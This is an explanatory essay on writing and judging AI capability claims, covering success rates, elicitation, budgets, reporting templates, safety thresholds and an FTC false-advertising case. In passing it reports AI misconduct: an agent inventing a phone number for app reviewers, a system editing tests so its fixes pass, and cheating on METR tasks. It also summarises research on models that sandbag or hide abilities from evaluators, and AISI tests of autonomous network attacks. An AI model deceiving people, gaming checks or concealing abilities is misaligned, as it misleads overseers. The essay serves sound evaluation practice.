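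In the first test, an AI agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This meant filling in Apple's forms, publishing a privacy policy and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded, but a person had to help once, when it could not find some login details it had stored. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number to give the reviewers.

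Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks miss this kind of ability because they require tasks that are cheap to run, precisely specified and easy to grade by machine. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have its Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, which is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that a large sample is needed to measure average performance but not to find out what is possible. An early demonstration gives others time to prepare. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because app stores may soon face large-scale automated spam.

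This is a good defence of the existence reading, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim much more. They accept that a single success gives little evidence of what to expect from a typical attempt, and that such tests can't rank models. But they describe the aim as finding the "upper bound" of what agents can do, and one success shows only that the limit is at least that high. A failure wouldn't establish the upper bound either, because the agent might have succeeded with another prompt or a larger budget.

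Human help is harder to judge. Removing a test that websites use to block automated visitors seems fair, because the test may have nothing to do with the ability in question. But keeping track of login details is part of publishing an app, so human help with this weakens the claim that the agent can do the whole job alone. Kapoor and colleagues call the intervention avoidable and report it, so readers can decide for themselves.

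Evaluators should state what they are trying to measure, record every intervention, report the costs, and analyse and release the logs. *Transect* (2026), a paper on long tests of AI agents, explains that the logs matter because a final score does not show abandoned strategies, recoveries or attempts to game the test. Evaluators should also report pass@k or the success rate for a given budget where they can afford it.

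Kapoor and colleagues also recommend watching the run as it happens and doing dry runs beforehand. Dry runs are sensible, but they count as attempts, so an evaluator who adjusts the set-up after each failed dry run and then publishes the run that worked should say how many dry runs there were and what changed between them.

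## When do failures justify saying that a system cannot do a task?

On the existence reading, one success is enough to show that a system can fix hard bugs, but no number of failures can show that it can't, because the next attempt might succeed. On other readings, much less evidence can justify saying "cannot". Suppose a system fails on five ordinary bugs chosen at random. A system that could fix half of all ordinary bugs would fail on all five only about 3% of the time, so a sceptic can fairly say that this one can't fix most of them. It would take far more failures to justify saying that it can't fix them at all.

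### The rule of three

As in the formula for pass@k, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. At the usual 95% level, statisticians treat a success rate as implausible once this chance falls below 5%. The highest plausible rate therefore satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

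p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even a low rate produces many successes if people run the system often enough:

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Expected successes in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
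| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Small tests are a poor basis for saying that a system cannot do a task. If the bug-fixing system's true success rate on the 20 hard bugs is 5%, a sceptic who runs it once on each bug has a 36% chance of seeing only failures.

Running three million tests to rule out a rare danger is usually impractical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs fewer tests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, see how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add requests, and extend the trend. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Unlike the rule of three, the method takes into account that a few unusual requests may be far more likely than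 the rest to produce the behaviour.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that some people tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with its randomness turned off. A model then gives the same answer every time, so 100 wrong answers to one question are no more informative than one. Even if a tester gets 100 independent failures on a single bug, the 3% limit applies only to that bug.

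### Three explanations for a failure

The rule of three gives the highest plausible success rate under the conditions of the test, but it doesn't explain the failures. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Someone who reads that an AI system failed every attempt should also ask how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

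Suppose the system tries 100 times to fix one hard bug and fails every time. It may lack the ability. Or it may have the ability but be unable to use it in this set-up, perhaps because the company didn't let it run the program. Harding and Sharadin describe this gap between competence and performance. The third possibility is that the company's tests rejected some correct fixes, for example because the tests required a particular error message.

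*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Claiming success requires a sound test, because otherwise the system may have cheated, while claiming inability requires a complete one. FrontierMath's original answer keys were not complete, so some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 100 times each may have been impossible to pass. A company can check its own tests for completeness by running them on several correct fixes written by different programmers and seeing whether all of them pass.

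Some failures are unrelated to the skill being tested. Kapoor and colleagues mention models that refuse a request because of their developer's policies, and faults in the computers running the test. A person can deal with such problems in a single long test but not across hundreds of tasks, so large benchmarks tend to count them as failures.

### Drawing out an ability

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a system's best performance. The writer Gwern Branwen argued, in a discussion of GPT-3, that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". GPT-3 might fail because of a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor settings, and could succeed once testers fixed these problems.

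Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, make a similar point with two definitions. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. A model possesses an ability if it would exhibit that ability with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. A prompt that tells a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Under this definition, it is difficult to show that a model doesn't possess an ability, because there may always be a good prompt that nobody has found.

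Better tools can greatly increase a model's success rate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of instances of a common type of software flaw. When another project gave the same model a better set-up, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The 5% result justified saying that the original system couldn't do this work, but it would have been wrong to conclude the same about the model.

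The effect of a larger budget varies much more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models far more text to work with than testers usually allow. These were the average gains on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
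| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so the gain is between one and two extra problems per model. The gains on the first two benchmarks also differed greatly between models. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is unsurprising, since its budget less than doubled. The HealthBench result is more informative because its budget grew about 600-fold with almost no improvement. A shortage of text was therefore probably not what held the models back, although different tools might still have helped.

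McFadyen and colleagues also let the models answer repeatedly, and counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the later answers added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. Few users could tell a model that its answer to an expert question was wrong, so the 25-point gain is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does show that a low score on a single answer is weak evidence of inability. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the tester hasn't found the system's limit.

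Heavy elicitation raises the opposite worry, that the help may supply the ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built supporting programs and instructions for weaker ones, on tasks that involved working out what other people believe. Over 72 runs, this produced large and reliable gains, but failures remained on problems with many layers of belief and deception, and on inferring people's goals from their actions. The paper describes the stronger model as building its understanding of the task into the support. The combined system can therefore do the tasks that improved, but the results don't establish that the weaker models already had those abilities or that they lacked the others.

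### Models that hide an ability

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether evaluators would notice, researchers train models to hide an ability unless a particular signal is present. They know the ability is still there, so they can measure how much of it an evaluator recovers.

Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that further training on a few good examples of the task often recovered nearly all of the hidden ability. When the task required a long answer, a single example was often enough to recover most of it. Training was less reliable when the examples were poor. This matters most for abilities beyond those of any human expert, because nobody can write good examples of them.

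In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), recovering a hidden ability was easier than telling whether a model was hiding one. A team of evaluators examined five models, two of which hid abilities. After 160 hours without training the models further, the team had classified only one correctly, missing one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly flagging all three that didn't. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both models that hid abilities, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. The study used one team and one final set of five models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from models trained to hide them than from a model that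 hides them for its own reasons.

More recent work supports that warning. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built test models that resist elicitation much better than earlier ones, though they don't claim the models would withstand every method. Evaluators' methods are improving as well. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports recovering hidden abilities by intervening inside the model, with little effect on its accuracy when it answers honestly.

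Failure that persists after training is stronger evidence of inability than failure with a prompt alone. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) adds an exception for models that recognise the training as a test and avoid showing what they can do. Researchers built this behaviour into nearly all the models in these experiments, and Finke and colleagues say that natural cases are scarce. For most everyday claims, a bad prompt or a missing tool is a more likely explanation than concealment. Safety testers have more reason to consider concealment, because wrongly concluding that a system cannot do a task could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

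### "No significant difference"

Experiments with people can also lead to claims of inability that go beyond the evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 or only the internet. Over eight weeks, people in both groups worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

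The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and a headline writer might have concluded that AI can't help novices with dangerous biology.

The trial couldn't support that headline. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. The real rates were so low that, even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only 36% of the time.

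Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) People with the models also got further through the steps of most tasks. These findings suggest a modest benefit, but the interval includes no effect. Hong and colleagues also chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

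The trial is evidence against the most alarming predictions, because an average improvement of much more than 2.6 times would be hard to reconcile with the combined results. But Hong and colleagues' summary says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is a firmer claim than the main result supports. The trial also measured what novices achieved after four hours of training in using language models. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image to the models, so more practised users might have got more out of them.

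### Claims that go out of date

A well-supported claim that AI cannot do a task may be true for only a few months. When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and it was fair to say that AI couldn't solve most of its problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, because they left 31 of the original 50 problems unchanged.

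The claim "AI can't solve Tier 4 problems" became false in 14 months, but "No model scored above about 5% on Tier 4 in July 2025" is still true and unlikely to mislead anyone about current systems. Researchers often publish claims like the first. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text could be checked gave the date of the test.

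The models in these papers were also well behind the best available when the tests took place. The median gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 10.45 points, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The problem is real, but its size is uncertain. They add that a larger gap doesn't necessarily make a finding less accurate. A finding that an old model can't diagnose a disease may also hold for the newest one, but someone has to rerun the test to find out.

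### Arguments from principle

Sometimes the way a system is built or set up shows that it can't do a task. A model with no access to outside information can't report the result of a football match played after its training ended, except by guessing. A system that can write at most 4,000 tokens can't produce a correction that needs 10,000. More attempts and better prompts don't remove these limits, so they are stronger grounds for claiming inability than any run of failures.

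To be convincing, an argument of this kind must show that the system really has the limitation, that the limitation rules out success, and that the task is the one people care about. Many arguments fail the first requirement once someone changes the system, since a model with web search can look up the match. Others prove something narrower than they seem to. For example, Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. So no AI system can detect every bug that makes a program run forever. This refutes the claim "it can find such bugs" if that means all of them, but the theorem doesn't rule out a system that finds 98% of the ones that programmers actually write.

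AI developers sometimes have to argue that their own systems cannot do a task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an "inability argument", the argument that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out what such an argument needs for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways harm could occur, chooses test tasks to stand in for them, specifies the test conditions and connects the results to the claim of safety.

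A developer who tests a system on an easier task in place of a harder, dangerous one needs evidence that failure on the first predicts failure on the second. Models sometimes do better on hard problems than on easier ones, as they did with the trivial versions of famous puzzles. Barnett and Thiergart argue more broadly that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a system can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has succeeded. They accept a weaker standard for deliberate misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than potential attackers at drawing out the ability. This is difficult but possible in principle.

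### Who has to prove what?

If every failure could be blamed on poor elicitation, no evidence would ever count against a claim of ability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis ran into this problem when he tested GPT-3. He took another user's prompt, which invited the model to answer nonsensical questions with "Yo be real", and added three examples to help it. He reported every question he tried with the expanded prompt. The model sometimes gave that answer to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. A defender could always reply that a still better prompt would have worked, but that is a guess until someone produces the prompt.

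When neither sceptics nor those who claim an ability have good evidence, it is accurate to say that nobody has shown whether the system can do the task. If sceptics carried the whole burden of proof, we would have to accept every claim of ability that nobody had disproved, including nearly everything people might claim for UNIFORM, the program that writes at random. Putting the whole burden on those who claim an ability would mean treating a dangerous ability as absent until someone demonstrated it, even if nobody had looked properly.

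Each side can also make its claim easier to check. A supporter who blames the prompt for a failure can write a better one and test it, unchanged, on new questions. A sceptic can say in advance what result would count as a success.

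## How should a claim be written for the decision it serves?

Anyone writing a capability claim should identify who will act on it before choosing a measure, because different readers need different claims from the same test results. A company that wants to leave its bug-fixing system running overnight needs to know how often the system fails, while a security agency worried about criminals using that system needs to know whether it ever succeeds at something harmful and how much an attacker would have to spend.

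### When one success is enough

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this risk with The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

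Ten attempts per version leave wide 95% intervals for the success rate, about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated network that the first version had failed to complete, so it probably is better, but the attempts at The Last Ones alone don't establish this.

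The difference between a 7% and a 30% success rate hardly matters to a security agency. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once at the 7% rate, and a 97% chance at the 30% rate.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker only money. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, the first failure might alert the security staff and end the attack, so the success rate on a single attempt would matter more than the chance of one success in ten. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. It doesn't claim to know whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

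The words "at least" are justified because the model's progress was still increasing with larger budgets up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. But all ten attempts were on the same network, so the interval applies to that network, not to company networks in general.

AISI also reports that the first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. This isn't a 69% success rate, because an attack that stops at step 22 hasn't taken over the network. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's data but measured progress by grouping the steps into nine milestones. Measuring partial progress can help a defender see where attacks tend to stall, and it distinguishes between models that all fail to finish.

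### When nobody checks the work

A system that works unattended has to get every step right, including the trivial ones. If a job has 20 steps and the system has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole job 82% of the time (0.99^20). With 100 such steps, it succeeds only 37% of the time. To complete the 20-step job 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each step.

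These figures hold only if any mistake ruins the job. A system that corrected half of its mistakes would complete the 20 steps about 90% of the time. Success rates on separate steps don't include these corrections, so evidence for unattended work should come from tests of whole jobs.

How reliable the system must be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that an attempt at a bug costs $2, that a person would reliably fix the same bug for $60, and that nobody notices a wrong fix until it has done damage costing L dollars. If p is the success rate, the system is cheaper when:

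2 + (1 − p) × L < 60

| Cost of each failure | Success rate above which the system is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $100 | 42% |
| $1,000 | 94.2% |
| $10,000 | 99.42% |

With its 70% success rate on ordinary bugs, the system could work unattended on a part of the program where mistakes do little harm, but not on the part that handles payments. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99.42%, the company would need about 515 successes in a row on different bugs. Averaging the damage from failures can also hide a rare disaster, such as the deletion of a live database, so a claim about unattended work should count and describe the worst failures.

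The company should look at the lower end of the confidence interval, because it loses money if the true rate is below the break-even point. If customers send the same few requests every day, it should also look at pass^k.

### When somebody checks the work

A much less reliable system can be worth using if someone checks each result before it does any harm. Suppose an attempt costs $2, a check costs $10 and is always correct, and a person who takes over after a failure costs another $60. If the system's success rate is p, the expected cost is 12 + (1 − p) × 60, which is less than the $60 cost of using the person alone whenever p is above 20%.

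The average success rate of the bug-fixing system, 62.6%, is far above 20%, but the company could still lose money by relying on it. These are the average costs per bug for its mix of 20 easy, 60 ordinary and 20 hard bugs:

| Policy | Average cost per bug |
|---|---|
| A person fixes every bug | $60.00 |
| One attempt, then a person | $34.44 |
| Two attempts, then a person | $30.56 |
| The system retries until it succeeds | $60.73 |
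| A person takes the hard bugs, and the system retries the others | $24.73 |

Retrying until every bug is fixed costs slightly more than paying a person to fix them all, because each hard bug takes 20 attempts on average and costs $240. Someone who knew only the average success rate would expect a cost of $12 ÷ 0.626, or about $19 per bug. A company that can't recognise hard bugs in advance should stop retrying a bug after two failures. By then about three-quarters of the bugs still unfixed are hard ones, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen to 20%, the break-even point.

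The cost of checking also changes the answer. If automatic tests check the fixes for free, the break-even rate falls to 3.3%, and even the hard bugs are worth retrying, at $40 each. If every fix needs a $40 review, the break-even rate rises to 70%, and the system saves nothing on ordinary bugs. A claim meant for this decision should therefore state the success rates by difficulty, the cost of an attempt and the verifier used, so that buyers can put in their own costs.

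### When the question is what comes next

Someone planning for next year's systems may learn more from pass@k than from the average success rate. The FrontierMath problems that models had solved at least once were mostly the ones that the next model solved, so rare successes on a problem were an early sign that later models would solve it regularly.

A forecaster also needs tests that stay the same from one year to the next, even if they understate what a system can do. To follow the trend in cyber capabilities, AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks, with a simple set-up and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this limit artificially lowers success rates, but without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. With the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, and it did the same on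 the sixth when AISI removed the limit.

AISI therefore used one budget to compare models over time and another, 40 times as large, to see how far an attack could get. Both choices are sensible. But a forecaster who compared an old result at the small budget with a new one at the large budget would see improvement that came partly from the larger budget. A security agency that relied on the small-budget results would underestimate the danger.

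### A form for the sentence

Most of these decisions need the same facts, though in different proportions. A full claim can follow this form:

> On *date*, *system and version, with its tools and settings*, attempted *number, kind and difficulty of instances*. It made *number of attempts* at each, with *budget* and *human help*. Judged by *success criterion*, it succeeded in *count and success rate, with a 95% interval*. Its known failures include *the failures that matter most to the reader*.

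For the bug-fixing system, the company might write:

> In March, version 2 of the system, which could run the program but not search the web, attempted 100 bugs from last year's customer reports. It made one attempt at each, with a limit of $2 and no human help. Its fixes passed our full set of tests for 63 bugs (95% interval 53% to 72%): all 20 bugs that needed a change to one file, 42 of the 60 that needed changes to two to five files, and 1 of the 20 that needed more. On two of the hard bugs, it edited the tests instead of the program, and we counted both as failures.

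The form includes a version as well as a name because a developer can change a system without renaming it. For example, AISI tested two versions that were both called Mythos Preview. The form also includes difficulty, measured on a scale that readers can apply to their own work, such as the number of files.

AISI has published a sentence of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates that the model, given 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's set-up, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in its test. The sentence is a good model because it includes the budget, the difficulty and the success rate, and limits the estimate to similar tasks. Adding a confidence interval and a date would improve it.

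Carro and colleagues' scheme for describing evaluations covers nearly the same points and adds baselines, the results that a score is compared with. A baseline is often worth adding to a claim, because a system that fixes 63% of bugs is more impressive if a junior programmer fixes 50% of them than if the programmer fixes 95%.

### Three claims rewritten

**"AI can solve open Erdős problems."** The short version could be:

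> In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 difficult open Erdős problems, with one attempt and up to $300 for each.

The full version would be:

> In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, which a mathematician had chosen for their difficulty and importance. It had up to $300 or 72 hours per problem and an offline library of mathematics papers, but no internet access. It solved two (3%), and the program Lean checked the proofs. It also solved a third, but the actual cost was $405, over the limit. In further attempts with varying budgets and set-ups, it brought its total to five problems but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others.

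It is better to report the two successes in 68 as a plain count than as an interval, which would suggest a prediction about other problems. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10%. That would be meaningful if the 68 problems were a random sample of a larger group, but a mathematician picked them deliberately.

**"Claude Mythos Preview can do 16-hour tasks."** The short version could be:

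> METR estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview would succeed at least half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours.

And the full one:

> In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours), and 80% of the time at tasks of about 3 hours. The tasks were self-contained and a program could score them. Most were in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents do worse on less tidy work. The people timed were new to each task, so an experienced employee might need less time. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable.

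An employer should quote the 80% figure first, because a system that fails half the time is seldom one to leave alone.

**"AI can take over company networks."** The short version could be:

> In a UK government test, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network without active defenders in 3 of 10 attempts.

The full version needs more about the conditions:

In spring 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts to attack one simulated company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three attempts (30%, 95% interval 7% to 65%), each with a limit of 100 million tokens. The testers told it to attack and gave it access to the network. There were no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts (95% interval 26% to 88%). The first version failed to complete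 a second network, which the newer one completed in three of ten attempts. AISI did not test well-defended networks.

AISI was equally careful in describing the failure. The second network included industrial equipment, but the first version of the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The headline "AI can't attack industrial systems" would have been unjustified then, and out of date once the newer version succeeded.

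### Existing rules for reporting results

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* that average scores hide where AI systems fail. They asked researchers to break results down by the features of the test instances and to publish the result for every instance. A company whose bugs differ from the tester's could then recalculate the success rate for its own mix of bugs.

Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card with four parts. On it, evaluators state what a higher score means and whether the task involves separate skills, such as spelling and causal reasoning. They list which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed, including the wording of questions, the model's settings and the use of repeated attempts. Where they can, they check whether the conclusion still holds under a different theory of capability.

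The card requires more thought about meaning than the sentence form does. Its last part would reveal a problem that a confidence interval misses, such as when METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated cheating. But the card doesn't specifically require the date, the cost or the known failures, which a buyer may need more than a theory of capability.

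Jo and Wilson expect some engineers to object that a benchmark is just a quick way to tell whether today's version is better than yesterday's. They accept this use but reply that it still rests on assumptions, which matter once someone repeats the score elsewhere. A score therefore seems to need a card only when it is used for more than an engineer's nightly comparison of two versions, for example when the marketing department puts it in an advertisement.

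NIST published draft official guidance on benchmark evaluations in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and covers setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the draft calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers point NIST to their findings on the reliability of AI agents.

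The July 2026 guide to automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which raise extra questions about tools and reliability, and refers readers to other guidance for those. This scope is reasonable for a technical guide, but it means that whoever writes the summary has to decide whether a score of 63% supports the claim that a system can fix bugs.

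STREAM, a more specific standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers how developers' model reports describe chemical and biological tests, and comes with a three-page template. A standard for one field can specify the details that matter there, such as how experts performed on the same questions, while a general standard has to leave more to judgement.

### What "cannot rule out" means

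AI developers also write capability claims into their safety policies as thresholds, and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. This definition specifies the kind of instance and the amount of help, but not how often the model must succeed, in how many attempts or at what cost. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

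In August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra reached the Critical level. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model needed them.

"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence. It doesn't mean that the model has the ability, or even that it probably does. Being unable to rule out a dangerous ability is a sound reason for precautions, because a developer who waited for proof might release a dangerous model in the meantime. But the phrase gives very little information about what the model can do, since no finite number of failures can rule out a very low success rate.

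The phrase can also reflect a lack of testing. Suppose a developer decides that a 10% success rate on a certain attack, with a stated budget, would be critical. If the model fails all 10 attempts, a success rate of up to 26% is still plausible, so the developer can't rule out that the model is over the threshold. If the same model is given 29 attempts and fails them all, the developer can rule that out for that set-up at the usual 95% level.

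A more informative statement would give the threshold and the results together:

> The model failed in all 10 attempts, each limited to $1,000. Success rates of up to 26% remain plausible. We treat a 10% success rate as critical, so we are applying the stricter safeguards while we test further.

A developer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dangerous test, but it could usually publish the number of attempts and successes without describing the attack. Readers could then tell whether the developer had found signs of the ability or had not tested enough.

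### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

In the United States, a misleading capability claim can also break the law. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, alleges that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported.

The 98.3% figure came from a real test. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. In their tests, it did very well on academic text and much worse on other kinds. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. According to the complaint, the company didn't test its tool on such text, and it advertised the academic result even though the students had also published the worse ones. It also advertised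 the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, which the model hadn't been trained on.

The students' best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%. The model identified only 53.2% of AI-written non-academic text as AI-written. The FTC did not distinguish between these two measures when it announced the case in April 2025. It gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content and compared the tool to a coin toss.

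Suppose both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, which the complaint doesn't establish. The model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 96% and 53% is 74.5%. It would therefore wrongly label about 4% of human texts as AI-written, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. Marketers who wanted to know whether a search engine would notice their AI-written text needed the 53.2% figure, and for them it was fair to compare the tool to a coin flip. A student whose teacher used the tool would care more about how often it wrongly accused people. Neither could get the figure they needed from "98% accurate". An honest advertisement could have read, "In tests on non-academic writing, the model behind this tool caught about half of the AI-written text."

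The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, settled the case without Workado admitting or denying the allegations. The order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The company must have that evidence each time it makes a claim, and the evidence must be recent enough. Workado must also keep any tests or complaints that count against its claims, which would make it harder to overlook failures.

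The public may never see this evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include that requirement, although one of its provisions still refers to it. The FTC also declined two organisations' requests to make independent testing compulsory. Workado's customers therefore have to rely on the FTC to look at the records.

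The order binds only Workado, but the FTC still treats false claims about AI as deception and pursues companies that misstate what their products can do. It has become less willing to punish a company for how others could misuse its product. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the agency in December 2025 cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could have helped users produce fake customer reviews. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, found the same division.

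### Can anyone read claims this long?

The full version of the network claim is nearly 120 words long. Few people will read it in a news report or say it in a meeting. If every claim had to be that complete, most people would go back to saying "it can" or "it can't".

The short versions answer this objection. The one about the network has 22 words, 16 more than "AI can take over company networks", and from those extra words readers learn that the network was simulated and undefended and that most attempts failed. Numbers often take about as much space as vague words. "In 3 of 10 attempts" is only slightly longer than "sometimes", and people who hear a claim with no number tend to assume a far higher rate.

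A short version of a claim is good enough if readers who act on it would not change their minds after reading the full version. "98% accurate" fails this test, because a marketer who learned that the figure came from academic text would not have bought the tool because of it. Adding that detail in a footnote would not have fixed the advertisement, since most buyers would never have read it. The short version has to include any condition that would change the decision, and the rest can go in the full version.

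The condition that matters depends on the audience. The owner of a small company needs to know that the simulated network had no defenders, but may not care about the number of tokens. An official who wants to know which criminals could afford such an attack needs to know the token budget, and a journalist comparing two models needs to know that both had the same budget.

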